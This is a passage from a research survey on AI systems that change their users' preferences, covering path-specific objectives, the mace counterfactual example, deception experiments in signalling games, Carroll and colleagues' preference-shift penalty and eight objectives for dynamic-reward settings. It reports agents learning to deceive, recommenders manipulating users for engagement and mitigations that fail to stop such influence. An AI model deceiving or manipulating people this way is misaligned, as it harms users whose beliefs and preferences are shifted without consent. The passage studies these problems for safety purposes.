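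Developers who want to limit side effects can penalise a system for moving users away from a reference state. Carey notes that this creates a new control incentive, because the system can then avoid the penalty by keeping users near that state. He thinks the penalty is appropriate when designers know how a variable should behave and want to prevent any drift. He prefers a path-specific objective when they object only to deliberate influence and are happy for users to discover new interests.

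### A longsword and a mace

In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman show another way the method can fail. Their example is a mobile game in which a program picks each new player's opponent and earns reward when the player spends money. The program can match a newcomer with a stronger player who has an expensive weapon. The newcomer loses, decides that the weapon was the reason and buys one. To prevent this, the developers reward the program for the purchases it predicts the newcomer would make if their ranking of the weapons had stayed the same.

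Suppose first that the choice is between a longsword and a flashier, more expensive sword that is no better. Losing to either sword teaches newcomers the same thing, that swords are useful. With the ranking held fixed, the program predicts that they will buy the longsword, which is cheaper, so it has no incentive to show them the flashier one.

Suppose the flashy sword is replaced by an expensive mace, again no better than the longsword. A newcomer who loses to a mace ranks maces more highly and also begins to learn how to use one. The two changes always occur together in the program's records, so the records don't show which one leads people to buy maces. If the program attributes the purchases to skill, holding the ranking fixed doesn't change its predictions, and it keeps matching newcomers with opponents who carry maces.

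The method fails here because the newcomer's skill, which the program is allowed to influence, carries much the same information as the ranking. Only data about people who learned to use the mace without changing their ranking would help, and such people may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The program would then base its treatment of every newcomer on what this artist did.

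In a comment, one of the researchers behind the original design agreed that a system can influence a variable as a side effect. He said they had changed the term "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to make that distinction clear. Armstrong replied that the problem was more dangerous than a side effect, because the system can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. The mace example supports his point, since the redesigned program picks the same opponents as the original one.

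The developers could treat skill as delicate too. But a commenter pointed out that each variable they protect this way makes the program less able to increase purchases. If they protected enough variables, it would be simpler to pick opponents at random.

### Blocking deception and teaching together

In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) found a similar limit in two small games. They used an earlier definition of deception by Ward and other colleagues. One agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the first agent does not believe it. In this definition, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the claim to be false.

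In the first game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It either defends or retreats, and an opponent who sees the action decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for the action that suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). The opponent wants to attack only a weak signaller and does best by attacking exactly when the signaller retreats. A weak signaller therefore gets 1 if it retreats and 2 if it defends, so ordinary training leads it to deceive the opponent by defending.

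Sahbane and colleagues then removed the arrow from the signaller's action to the opponent's decision. The signaller could no longer gain reward in training by influencing the opponent, so it learned to retreat when weak, which was the best honest policy.

In the second game, the signaller sees a number and sends a report to another player, who bets on what the number is. The signaller earns reward when the bet is correct, but in one round out of ten, on average, it would earn more from a particular wrong bet. Without any intervention, it learned to lie in those rounds and report honestly in the rest. When the researchers removed the path through the other player's decision, every report earned the same reward, and the signaller learned nothing.

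Sahbane and colleagues say that this use of path-specific objectives prevents an agent from deceiving people, but also from persuading, teaching or coordinating with them. A chat assistant is closer to the second game than to the first, because most of its usefulness comes from changing what the user knows. Its developers therefore can't remove every path through the user's beliefs. They would have to decide which beliefs the assistant may influence, and they can't get that answer from a diagram.

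The researchers had more success in the second game with shielding, which checks each improved policy for deception and adopts it only if it passes. The signaller then learned to report honestly in every round. But the check compares each new policy with a reference policy, so the procedure must start from a policy the designers already know is safe. The check also tests every possible situation, which is easy in a one-step game with a handful of combinations, but Sahbane and colleagues warn that it may become intractable in anything larger.

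## Penalising a recommender for moving preferences off a reference path

A recommender with no incentive to change its users can still change them by accident, and path-specific objectives are safe only if users are stable enough to withstand this accidental influence. In their 2022 paper on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues propose a method that avoids this assumption. Before deploying a new recommender, developers predict how it would change its users' preferences. They compare the prediction with a reference path, a course of preferences they consider safe, and penalise the recommender in training for the difference.

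They argue that removing the incentive to manipulate users isn't enough, citing earlier simulations in which even myopic recommenders moved users in systematically undesirable ways. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, adds that making a system myopic artificially limits what it can do. Ordinary engagement measures don't help either, because they don't account for changes in preferences. A recommender could completely change someone's tastes and still score well as long as the person stayed engaged. Every recommender influences people somehow, so on this view developers should estimate a recommender's influence before choosing it.

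### Learning preferences from logged choices

In the paper's model, the recommender shows the user a selection of items, called a slate, at each step $t$, and the user picks one. A list of numbers $u_t$ describes the user's preferences at that step, and a list $x_t$ describes the chosen item. The item's engagement value is $\hat r_t(u_t) = u_t^\top x_t$, which is high when the item matches the preferences. The platform logs the slates and the choices but not the preferences.

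Krueger and colleagues, like Evans and Kasirzadeh, wrote by hand the rules for how their simulated users change. Carroll and colleagues instead train a neural network to learn from logs how users change. The network receives a user's slates and choices so far and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. A fixed formula, the choice model, turns this distribution into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next slate, and training adjusts the network when the prediction is wrong.

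To test a new recommender, developers have it produce a slate, then sample a choice from the network's predicted probabilities. They add the slate and the choice to the user's history and repeat. Many such runs show how the recommender would change the preferences of a group of users.

The developers have to supply the choice model. If someone clicks on more partisan posts in June than in January, his preferences may have changed, or he may have become less careful about what he clicks, and the developers can't tell which from clicks alone. Carroll and colleagues say that some such assumption is almost necessary. When they gave the network a somewhat inaccurate choice model, its estimates of preferences were still close to the best possible ones. Its errors in predicting choices, which a real platform could observe, also gave a good indication of how inaccurate the choice model was.

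Earlier recommenders have already influenced the users in the logs, so a forecast that starts from users' current preferences includes the effects of that influence. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a second network to infer each user's initial preferences from later choices, then simulate how those preferences would have changed under another recommender. The inferred preferences were generally somewhat less accurate than the forward predictions, and they go back only as far as the user's first logged choices.

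### Measuring distance from a safe path

Carroll and colleagues call changes that the developers trust "safe shifts". For a recommender $\pi$, they measure the distance between the preferences it induces and those on a safe path as

$$D(u^{\pi}_{0:T},\,u^{\text{safe}}_{0:T}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\hat r_t(u^{\pi}_t,\pi) - \hat r_t(u^{\text{safe}}_t,\pi)\right]$$

Both terms measure the value of the items the user picks under $\pi$. The first uses the preferences the user has developed under $\pi$, and the second uses the preferences the user would have had on the safe path.

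They use two safe paths. One holds the user's initial preferences $u_0$ fixed, which they call very crude because people change anyway. The other is the natural preference shift, meaning the preferences $u^{\text{rnd}}_t$ that the user would have developed with a random recommender. Subtracting both distances from engagement gives, after rearranging, a training objective of the form

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top\left(u^{\pi}_t + w_1 u_0 + w_2 u^{\text{rnd}}_t\right)\right]$$

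where $x_t$ is the item the user picks under $\pi$, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights. The experiments give all three terms equal weight. An item then scores well if it suits the user as he is now, as he was at the start and as he would have been with a random feed.

The penalty weakens the incentive to change the user but doesn't remove it, because the first term still rewards engagement that comes from changed preferences. In the toy feed, with clicks as the measure of engagement, the outcome depends on the reference. For a moderate reader, the slanted post gets 0.8 clicks after converting him. It would get 0.3 under his original preferences and 0.55 under the preferences he would have after seeing a random post, for a total of 1.65. The balanced post gets 0.5 in each case, or 1.5 in total, so the penalised feed still shows the slanted post and converts him. If the developers replace the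 random feed with a policy of balanced posts as the reference, the slanted post's total falls to 1.4 and the feed shows the balanced post.

$D$ also misses some preference changes, which is odd for a method intended to catch side effects. It depends on how much the two versions of the user value the items he picks, so a change that doesn't affect those values doesn't count. If a feed turned a moderate into a partisan and then showed him only balanced posts, which moderates and partisans click on equally often, $D$ would be zero for those later posts.

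### Simulated users with two attractors

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. Each user's preferences are represented as a direction on a circle, initially around 130°, and so is each item. Users choose items partly at random, but their choices are more predictable when their preferences are near 80° and most predictable near 270°. A recommender can get more engagement from predictable users, so optimising for engagement tends to move preferences towards these two regions. Users also tend to adopt preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy, and they base that expectation on the most common items in the current slate.

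A recommender trained by reinforcement learning with a long horizon drove users' preferences away from their initial state and concentrated them in one region. A myopic recommender did the same to a lesser degree. With a random recommender, preferences stayed more diffuse and drifted towards the other attractor.

In the first set of experiments, the researchers used the exact dynamics of the simulated users for training and scoring. The table gives the engagement value of the chosen items, summed over each run, under the three sets of preferences:

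| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, unpenalised | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning, unpenalised | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Unpenalised reinforcement learning gets the most engagement, but with items the users would originally have found worthless. The unpenalised myopic recommender does better than this on both safe paths, but far worse than penalised reinforcement learning. This supports the argument that a short horizon isn't enough, at least for users who behave like these.

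The penalty reduces engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but few platforms would agree. The improvement in the sum is also less impressive than it looks, because the penalised recommender trained on this sum while the unpenalised one trained on only the first column. The result shows that a recommender can learn to satisfy the penalised objective, but not that users are better off. Carroll and colleagues defend the sum as a way of hedging. They don't know how heavily to penalise a change in preferences, but current systems don't penalise it at all, which they consider wrong.

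In the last row, the items suit the users' initial preferences (6.21) better than their actual ones (5.28), so the distance from the initial preferences is −0.93 and the penalty becomes a bonus. A recommender can earn this bonus by recommending items that suit tastes users have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system trained only to minimise the distance from initial preferences would act to keep users' preferences from changing. They also concede that no list of safe shifts will be complete, so their method penalises harmless changes missing from the list.

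### Scoring with a learned model

A real platform wouldn't know its users' exact dynamics, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the comparison with a network trained on logs. They generated 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each and used 7,500 of them for training. They then trained new recommenders on users simulated by the network, and scored all the long-horizon recommenders with both the exact dynamics and the network:

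| Recommender | Sum under exact dynamics | Sum estimated by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised, trained on exact dynamics | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalised, trained on exact dynamics | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Unpenalised, trained on the network | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalised, trained on the network | 15.52 | 15.15 |

Both penalised recommenders still rank above both unpenalised ones when the network scores them, but they swap places with each other, perhaps because one of them was trained on that same network. The size of the difference is less reliable than the ranking. The network gives the worst recommender more than twice its true score, so a developer who approved any system scoring above, say, 7 would have approved it.

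The logs also contained an unusually large amount of data from the reference policy. In half of the trajectories, the logging policy showed the random recommender's slate 80% of the time, so about 40% of all logged slates came from the reference policy. Carroll and colleagues did this to represent a platform that had already used something similar to the safe policy. A platform that has personalised nearly every feed would have much less evidence about how a random feed affects people.

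### Is a random feed natural?

Carroll and colleagues start from the ideal of an "omniscient" user, who can see and process all the available content and fully controls how his preferences develop. This differs from the user the word "natural" suggests, whom nothing has influenced. No omniscient user exists, so they approximate one with random slates, reasoning that these at least remove the recommender's agency.

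But someone with a random feed is far from omniscient, since they see only a small sample of items, most of little interest to them. The sample also reflects the catalogue, so if most uploads are about one subject, most of a random feed will be too. The simulation avoids this problem by spreading content evenly around the circle. Even there, the random feed lets users drift towards an attractor, a region where they are easier to predict and satisfy. In the models of *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), every item a person sees can shift their preferences, including items picked at random. Developers therefore have to justify choosing a random recommender as the reference policy, as they would any other.

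Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, call the reasoning behind the penalty promising but find "the execution" lacking. They object that people welcome some changes to their preferences. One of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. If a cooking feed gradually got him to like them, his preferences would move away from his initial ones, and probably from those he would have had with a random feed, so the penalty would apply. They propose that recommenders learn people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences, and ask for consent before changing what people prefer.

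This would deal with the mushrooms, but it makes meta-preferences the new baseline, and Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could aim to change those first. Carroll and colleagues add in their 2023 paper on manipulation that some meta-preferences, such as a wish to spend less time on the platform, conflict with the platform's interests.

### Evidence from real users

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment in which an Indian video and image app with about 200 million users tried something close to the random recommender. From February to December 2023, the app replaced personalised recommendations with random ones for about 2 million people and kept about 6 million others as a control group. Kalra analysed roughly 232,000 active Hindi-language users and focused on "toxic" posts, many of which attacked India's Muslim minority.

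In the first month, people with the random feed saw 27% fewer toxic posts and spent 35% less time on the app. Surveys after the experiment found no difference in political attitudes between the groups and were precise enough to rule out differences of 5 percentage points. Kalra concludes that existing tastes mostly drive what people do online.

The experiment shows that a random feed can be unnatural. The app assigned each person random preferences close to the average user's, so people saw roughly an average feed. Those who had previously seen the fewest toxic posts saw about 13 in a month instead of 10. If the app used this feed as its reference path, it would treat the extra exposure as part of how those people naturally develop. The most affected users also spent more time on other apps, where other algorithms may have chosen what they saw. Carroll and colleagues' simulated users can't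 leave, because they must pick an item at every step.

The lack of a difference in attitudes is some evidence against large preference shifts, but these people had used the personalised feed before the experiment began, and its earlier effects may have persisted. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, switching the algorithm off didn't reverse its effect on opinions, possibly because people kept following accounts they had found through it. After seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people newly assigned to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological setting, so the algorithm can influence even a chronological feed. Kalra's users rarely follow accounts, so any lasting influence there would have to work in some other way.

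Neither experiment estimated how individual preferences develop, and Kalra's model of users assumes fixed preferences. Estimating such changes from ordinary logs is difficult because someone who watches one thriller after another may have acquired a taste for them or may always have had it. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), which uses data from Netflix, calls separating these two explanations a long-standing problem in economics. Random variation in what people are shown helps with this. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) argues that systems which pick content partly by chance are constantly running small experiments, which platforms could use if they logged a little more about each interaction. But such logs make it easier to estimate how one item affects the next click than how a new recommender would change someone over a year.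 No platform seems to have published a test of the penalised objective on its own users.

Researchers have measured preference change more directly among users of chat assistants. In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. The researchers asked them immediately afterwards, so the effect might have been short-lived, which was one reason for the month-long study with OpenAI. To penalise this change, a developer would need a reference path, but an assistant has no obvious equivalent of a random feed. The reference might be a deliberately dull assistant, a conversation with a friend or no conversation at all, and each could give a different estimate of how far the assistant had moved the person's preferences.

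## Eight objectives for a user whose preferences the system can change

The penalised recommender gives equal weight to three versions of the same user. In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues ask which version should judge the system. They suppose that developers know how a person would judge the system in every state the person could reach, and how each of the system's actions would change the person's state. Even then, the developers must choose which judgements to train the system on.

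### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The usual formula for reinforcement learning has one reward function and treats the user's opinions as part of the situation $s_t$. Carroll and colleagues take the opinions out and give them a symbol of their own. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle$$

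$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of external situations, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, and $\Theta$ is the set of user states that could occur under some policy. $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probabilities of the next situation and the next user state. $R_\theta$ is a separate reward function for each user state $\theta$. It records how a person in that state would score any step, including steps that take place while he is in a different state. (A sober person can have firm views about what his friends should let him do when he is drunk.)

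The paper's main example has yet another Bob. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. The rewards are:

| Who scores the step | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see this material, even when he believes it, whereas influenced Bob always wants to see it, even when he has stopped believing it. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every $R_\theta$, and Bob's case clearly qualifies.

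Suppose the system's reward at each step is the score Bob would give at the time. The first conspiracy theory scores −100 and each later one scores 100. Over two steps, influencing him totals 0 and doing nothing totals 20. Over three steps, influencing him totals 100 and doing nothing totals 30, so influencing him gives the higher total over three or more steps.

Putting $\theta$ back into the situation and using a single reward function that depends on it doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the developers still have to decide which $\theta$ scores each step. The user's $\theta$ at that moment is only one option. Once they have chosen, they can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary one with a fixed reward, if necessary by including the whole history in the situation. The new notation therefore doesn't settle the choice, but it does make it harder to overlook.

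### Influence compared with doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy $\pi^*$ makes the user state develop differently than it would under inaction:

$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi^*) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Here $\xi^\theta$ is the whole sequence of user states, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy that always does nothing. Bob's system has this incentive with a horizon of three but not with a horizon of two. When the horizon is three, every optimal policy makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing never does.

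The instrumental control incentive from causal diagrams exists only if reward depends on what the system does to the user. Carroll and colleagues' definition of an incentive for influence applies however the influence comes about. Suppose developers reward a system only for acting as randomly as possible. No path in the diagram runs through the user to that reward, so there is no control incentive. But if random actions change people in ways that inaction wouldn't, the system still has an incentive for influence under their definition. Their definition resembles Carey's impact incentive, with inaction as the reference policy.

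They describe it as broader than the diagram-based definition. It does catch more harmful cases, but it also excludes some cases that the diagram-based definition includes. In an earlier version of the toy feed, converting a moderate reader would have lowered his clicks, so the best policy was to leave his opinions unchanged. That feed has an instrumental control incentive over his opinions, but it has no incentive for influence in the new sense if showing balanced posts counts as doing nothing.

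The wider coverage makes the check harder. Developers can search a diagram for a path using only its arrows, but to apply the new definition they must know how the user would develop under the optimal policy and under inaction. They must also define inaction. In the paper's clickbait example, the feed has to show something, so Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because a feed ranked by upvotes would probably show it. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default instead, a feed that showed only clickbait would count as having no influence on users.

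### Longer and shorter horizons

Bob's arithmetic is an instance of a more general pattern. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem for a simple kind of DR-MDP with two user states, the original $\theta_0$ and a changed one $\theta_\Delta$. Nothing happens by chance, only a particular action changes the user, and the user can't change back. The system earns the score that the user would give at each moment, and $\bar r(\pi, s, \theta)$ is its long-run average reward per step under policy $\pi$, starting from situation $s$ and user state $\theta$. Suppose that for some policy $\pi$ and some positive number $\epsilon$,

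$$\bar r(\pi, s'_\Delta, \theta_\Delta) - \max_{\pi_0 \in \Pi_0} \bar r(\pi_0, s_0, \theta_0) > \epsilon$$

where $s'_\Delta$ is the situation just after the change and $\Pi_0$ contains the policies that never change the user. Then there is an incentive for influence whenever the horizon is long enough. In words, if a changed user would eventually give higher average scores than the original user ever could, a system that looks far enough ahead will change him, as the toy feed did once its horizon reached 34 days.

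Bob doesn't quite fit the theorem, because he recovers when the system stops influencing him, but the same reasoning applies. If natural Bob scored the conspiracy theories at −1,000 instead of −100, influencing him would become worthwhile from the thirteenth step instead of the third. However much he disliked them, influencing him would be worthwhile over a long enough horizon.

Short horizons are safer in two respects. A system can't learn a form of influence that takes longer to carry out than its horizon, and it has no incentive to use one that takes longer than that to make up for the reward lost in carrying it out. But a system with a short horizon also ignores the later losses that influence causes. Someone who clicks on a misleading headline today may trust the feed less tomorrow. In the clickbait example, a feed with a horizon of one shows clickbait to any user who still trusts it.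 With a longer horizon, the feed shows real news until the last step, then switches to clickbait because losing the user's trust can no longer reduce its future reward.

YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues warn that the same change could reward a feed for encouraging addictive habits, which take time to form. They also construct a case in which influence yields a reward of −10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while inaction yields 1 at every step. Influence is the best policy only for horizons from 6 to 15, so a developer who tested this system at horizons of 5 and 20 would miss the incentive.

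### Which version of the user keeps the score

Since no horizon is safe in general, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in which of the user's states are used to evaluate the system. In the table, $R_\theta$ is short for $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ and $H$ is the horizon. Under each objective, the system maximises the expected value of the sum shown.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Reference it needs |
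|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$ | None |
| Final reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}$ | None |
| Initial reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}$ | The user's initial state |
| Natural-shift reward | $\sum_t \sum_\theta \mathbb{P}(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta$ | The inaction policy |
| Constrained real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$, using only policies with $\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$ | The inaction policy |
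| Myopic reward | $R_{\theta_t}$ for the current step only | None |
| Privileged reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}$ | A user state $\theta^*$ that someone chooses |
| ParetoUD | A policy that every user state scores at least as highly as inaction | The inaction policy and all reachable user states |

Real-time reward is attractive because the person living through a moment seems best placed to judge it. A recommender that maximises total clicks roughly follows this objective. Bob's case shows the danger, but one can reply that influenced Bob really is more satisfied. Another of the paper's examples is harder to dismiss. The original user scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the changed user scores them at 25 and 20, so both prefer inaction at every step. Over three steps, inaction earns only 15, while influencing the user twice and then doing nothing earns 0, 20 and 25, for a total of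 45. The original user would score this second policy at 5 and inaction at 15, and the changed user would score them at 65 and 75. Real-time reward therefore selects a policy that both versions of the user rank below inaction, because the changed user gives higher scores to everything.

Final reward scores outcomes by the preferences the user has at the end, because people often understand their own interests better in hindsight. Some writers on nudging (steering people's choices without forbidding any) similarly judge a nudge by whether the person feels better off once it has worked. But nothing in this objective stops the system from changing users' preferences so that they approve of the result. Even with a horizon of one, the system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because influenced Bob scores the step at 100 and natural Bob would score inaction at only 10.

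Carroll and colleagues compare RLHF for language models to final reward, with each word or word fragment as a step, because raters judge an answer after reading it. If a step is instead a whole answer in a conversation, the same training looks more like myopic reward. So the objective a developer finds in a real training method depends partly on what they count as a step.

### Lock-in and the reluctant poet

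Initial reward scores everything by the user's original preferences, even after they change, much as the frozen click predictor did. If Bob starts in his natural state, the system leaves him alone. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his preferences, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he then recovers by chance, the best policy under this objective is to turn him back into a conspiracy theorist.

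Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a man called Charlie while he still approves of his unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot then encourages those patterns, even if he would eventually have questioned them. Updating the reward model regularly may not help, because a user the system has kept in one state can sincerely ask to stay in it.

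A story based on *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game, shows how real-time and initial reward can lead to opposite kinds of interference. A robot helps a player who enjoys delivering plates but not onions, and who comes to like whichever job they do. Each dish takes three onions and one plate, so a player who likes onions has more to enjoy. Under real-time reward, the robot has an incentive to block the plates until the player gives up and starts on the onions. Under initial reward, it has an incentive to keep the player away from onions altogether, even when delivering one would help the team. (The researchers reasoned this through and did not train a robot to do it.)

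Initial reward can also push someone away from the preferences it is meant to serve. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Their Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy, and he isn't pursuing it. His assistant could motivate him, but once he became a poet, he would hate it. Initial reward scores every step by Derek's original preferences, so the assistant gets him to write and keeps him writing. His new preferences give each of those steps a score of −10. However low that score was, the assistant would do the same, because initial reward doesn't count his new preferences.

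Natural-shift reward is meant to avoid lock-in by scoring each step with the preferences the user would have developed without the system. The natural preference shift and the policy baseline for path-specific objectives both resemble it. Under this objective, Charlie could outgrow his old habits if he would have done so anyway, but if he needed help to question them, the chatbot would get no credit for helping. The objective doesn't help Derek either. He would have stayed ambitious without the system, so it still scores every step by his ambitious preferences. Similarly, in the clickbait example, a user who saw only real news would keep trusting the feed and score clickbait highly, so the feed shows it constantly, even after the actual user has become disillusioned.

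### Forbidding influence

Constrained real-time reward, which Carroll and colleagues propose, allows only policies under which the user's preferences change exactly as they would if the system did nothing. This prevents influence by definition, but in most of the paper's examples it also leaves inaction as the only option.

Myopic reward removes the incentive to change a user now for more reward later, though it doesn't forbid doing so. It fails with clickbait, and developers can't always tell whether a system is myopic. Carroll and colleagues point to YouTube in 2016, where the recommender chose each video by its predicted effect on the watch time of the whole session. If developers keep retraining such a predictor on the behaviour of users who watched its latest recommendations, each round improves on the previous policy. With accurate enough predictions, the process converges on the policy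 that long-horizon reinforcement learning would have found. Carroll and colleagues concede that predictions are noisy in practice and that real platforms also filter and reorder videos, so nobody knows how closely practice follows this argument.

Privileged reward always evaluates outcomes by the preferences the user has in one chosen state. That state could be real, such as being energetic rather than tired, or ideal, such as knowing more and thinking faster. The objective is sound if the chosen state is the right one, but choosing that state is the original problem. As with Derek, a system that serves the preferences of one state can still move the real user out of it.

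### A veto for every version of the user

The researchers' other proposal, ParetoUD, permits influence if every version of the user would accept it. Write $EU_\theta(\pi)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average when user state $\theta$ scores every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable, the "UD" in the name, if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

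Among such policies, the system picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other policy scores higher in one user state without scoring lower in another. The rule never adds scores from different states, so it doesn't matter if the user gives generally higher scores in one of them.

This objective works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Whichever career Taylor ends up in, Taylor will prefer to have been encouraged toward it, but will still prefer the other career to staying undecided. Taylor now also prefers either career to staying undecided, so the system may encourage either one.

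Most cases have less agreement, and a single objection blocks a policy. $\Theta$ also includes every state the system could produce, even those reachable only through manipulation. Suppose an assistant could teach natural Bob to check his sources, but could also turn him into a conspiracy theorist. The conspiracy theorist Bob would probably object to the lessons, so the rule would forbid them, even though that Bob may never exist. The more ways a system can change people, the more of these hypothetical objectors its policy must satisfy.

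ParetoUD can also permit unpleasant influence. In one example, a man drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and drinks two. The frightened man is miserable and scores his two units at −5. His original self scores two units at 0, which is better than the −1 he gives to one unit, because his scores leave out the anxiety needed to get there. Of the five examples in which Carroll and colleagues compare all eight objectives, this is the only one where ParetoUD does anything other than the default, and they mark the result as hard to assess. They acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly score a move from one user state to another. The functions therefore can't directly represent a person's objection to the means of persuasion, whatever its result.

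### How much rests on the examples

The next table gives the best policies in four of those five examples. It leaves out privileged reward, which depends on whose preferences the developers choose. In the last column, Diana is tired and lying on the couch, scrolling through bad news. A training app can nudge her to exercise. She objects to the nudges when she is tired but wants them once she has energy.

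| Objective | Bob, starting natural | Derek | Clickbait | Diana, starting tired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Influence | Leave alone | News until the last step | Nudge |
| Final | Influence | Encourage until the last step | News | Nudge |
| Initial | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait | Leave alone |
| Natural-shift | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait | Leave alone |
| Constrained real-time | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Leave alone |
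| Myopic | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait | Leave alone |
| ParetoUD | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Leave alone |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be much use, but they have not proved that every possible objective must fail. Their theorem covers only real-time reward, and the rest of their argument relies on short scenarios with invented numbers. They defend these scenarios as proofs that failures exist, which is fair, because one counterexample is enough to show that an objective isn't always safe. But a counterexample doesn't show how often the objective fails, or that it would fail in a narrow product whose designers understand well how users' preferences might change.

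They reply that general assistants and social feeds don't have narrow domains. Diana and Bob have the same numbers, so every objective treats them alike, as the table shows. Someone who wants the app to nudge Diana and the feed to leave Bob alone can't get both results from one objective. A critic could answer that the two cases look identical only because the model leaves out everything that distinguishes exercise from conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues partly concede this. But they doubt that developers could ever elicit all the relevant detail from people, and it is hard to see how a reward learned from ratings or clicks would include it.

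The verdicts are open to dispute too. Carroll and colleagues count encouraging Derek as a failure, though they say readers may reject their labels. Many people knowingly choose work that makes them miserable and would resent a friend who talked them out of it. Without Derek, the case against natural-shift reward depends mainly on clickbait, where the problem may be how preferences are measured. A trusting user "prefers" clickbait only in the sense that he clicks on it. If the developers had asked him, he might well have said he wanted real news, and both initial and natural-shift reward would then have served him well. The researchers answer that no known method recovers what people truly want, so errors of this kind will persist. That is a good reason for caution, but it makes clickbait an example of bad measurement more than of changing preferences.

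Another objection concerns the numbers assigned to Bob. If influenced Bob's 100 is accurate, perhaps the system ought to convert him, and if natural Bob really minded, his −100 should be more negative for longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues reply that influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, and each Bob would keep adjusting his scores to outweigh the other's. More fundamentally, adding the scores assumes that 100 from one Bob means the same as 100 from the other. Real-time reward needs no user baseline, but it does need this common scale, which nobody has a way to check.

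The comparison also assumes that developers know far more than they would in practice. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because versions of a user would still disagree even if developers had perfect knowledge. That argument holds for choosing an objective, but the assumption is a drawback for detecting incentives in a real system, because the method requires knowing every state a user could reach and how a user in each state would respond to the system. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning this from many different people, assuming that people in the same state judge and change in the same way.

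They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. According to a later paper, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), whether a developer should respect a change in people's moral preferences depends on why it happened. A system should perhaps ignore drift that occurs because people have stopped weighing all the information, but it should follow their later answers if they have gradually worked out what they think. The answers could look the same in both cases, so a developer couldn't choose between initial and final reward from a record of the answers alone.

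*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system can satisfy people's expressed preferences by shaping what they want, so satisfying those preferences doesn't show that it respects their agency. The paper proposes guiding how preferences develop over time, but somebody would still have to choose the direction, as with privileged reward. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the worry about lock-in to whole societies, where systems tied to people's past preferences would fall further behind as norms change. It cites Kanwal and Tran (2026), who see alignment as "regulating how AI systems influence the evolution of human preferences". A regulator would again need to estimate how those preferences would have evolved without the systems.

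## Chat assistants trained on simulated users' approval

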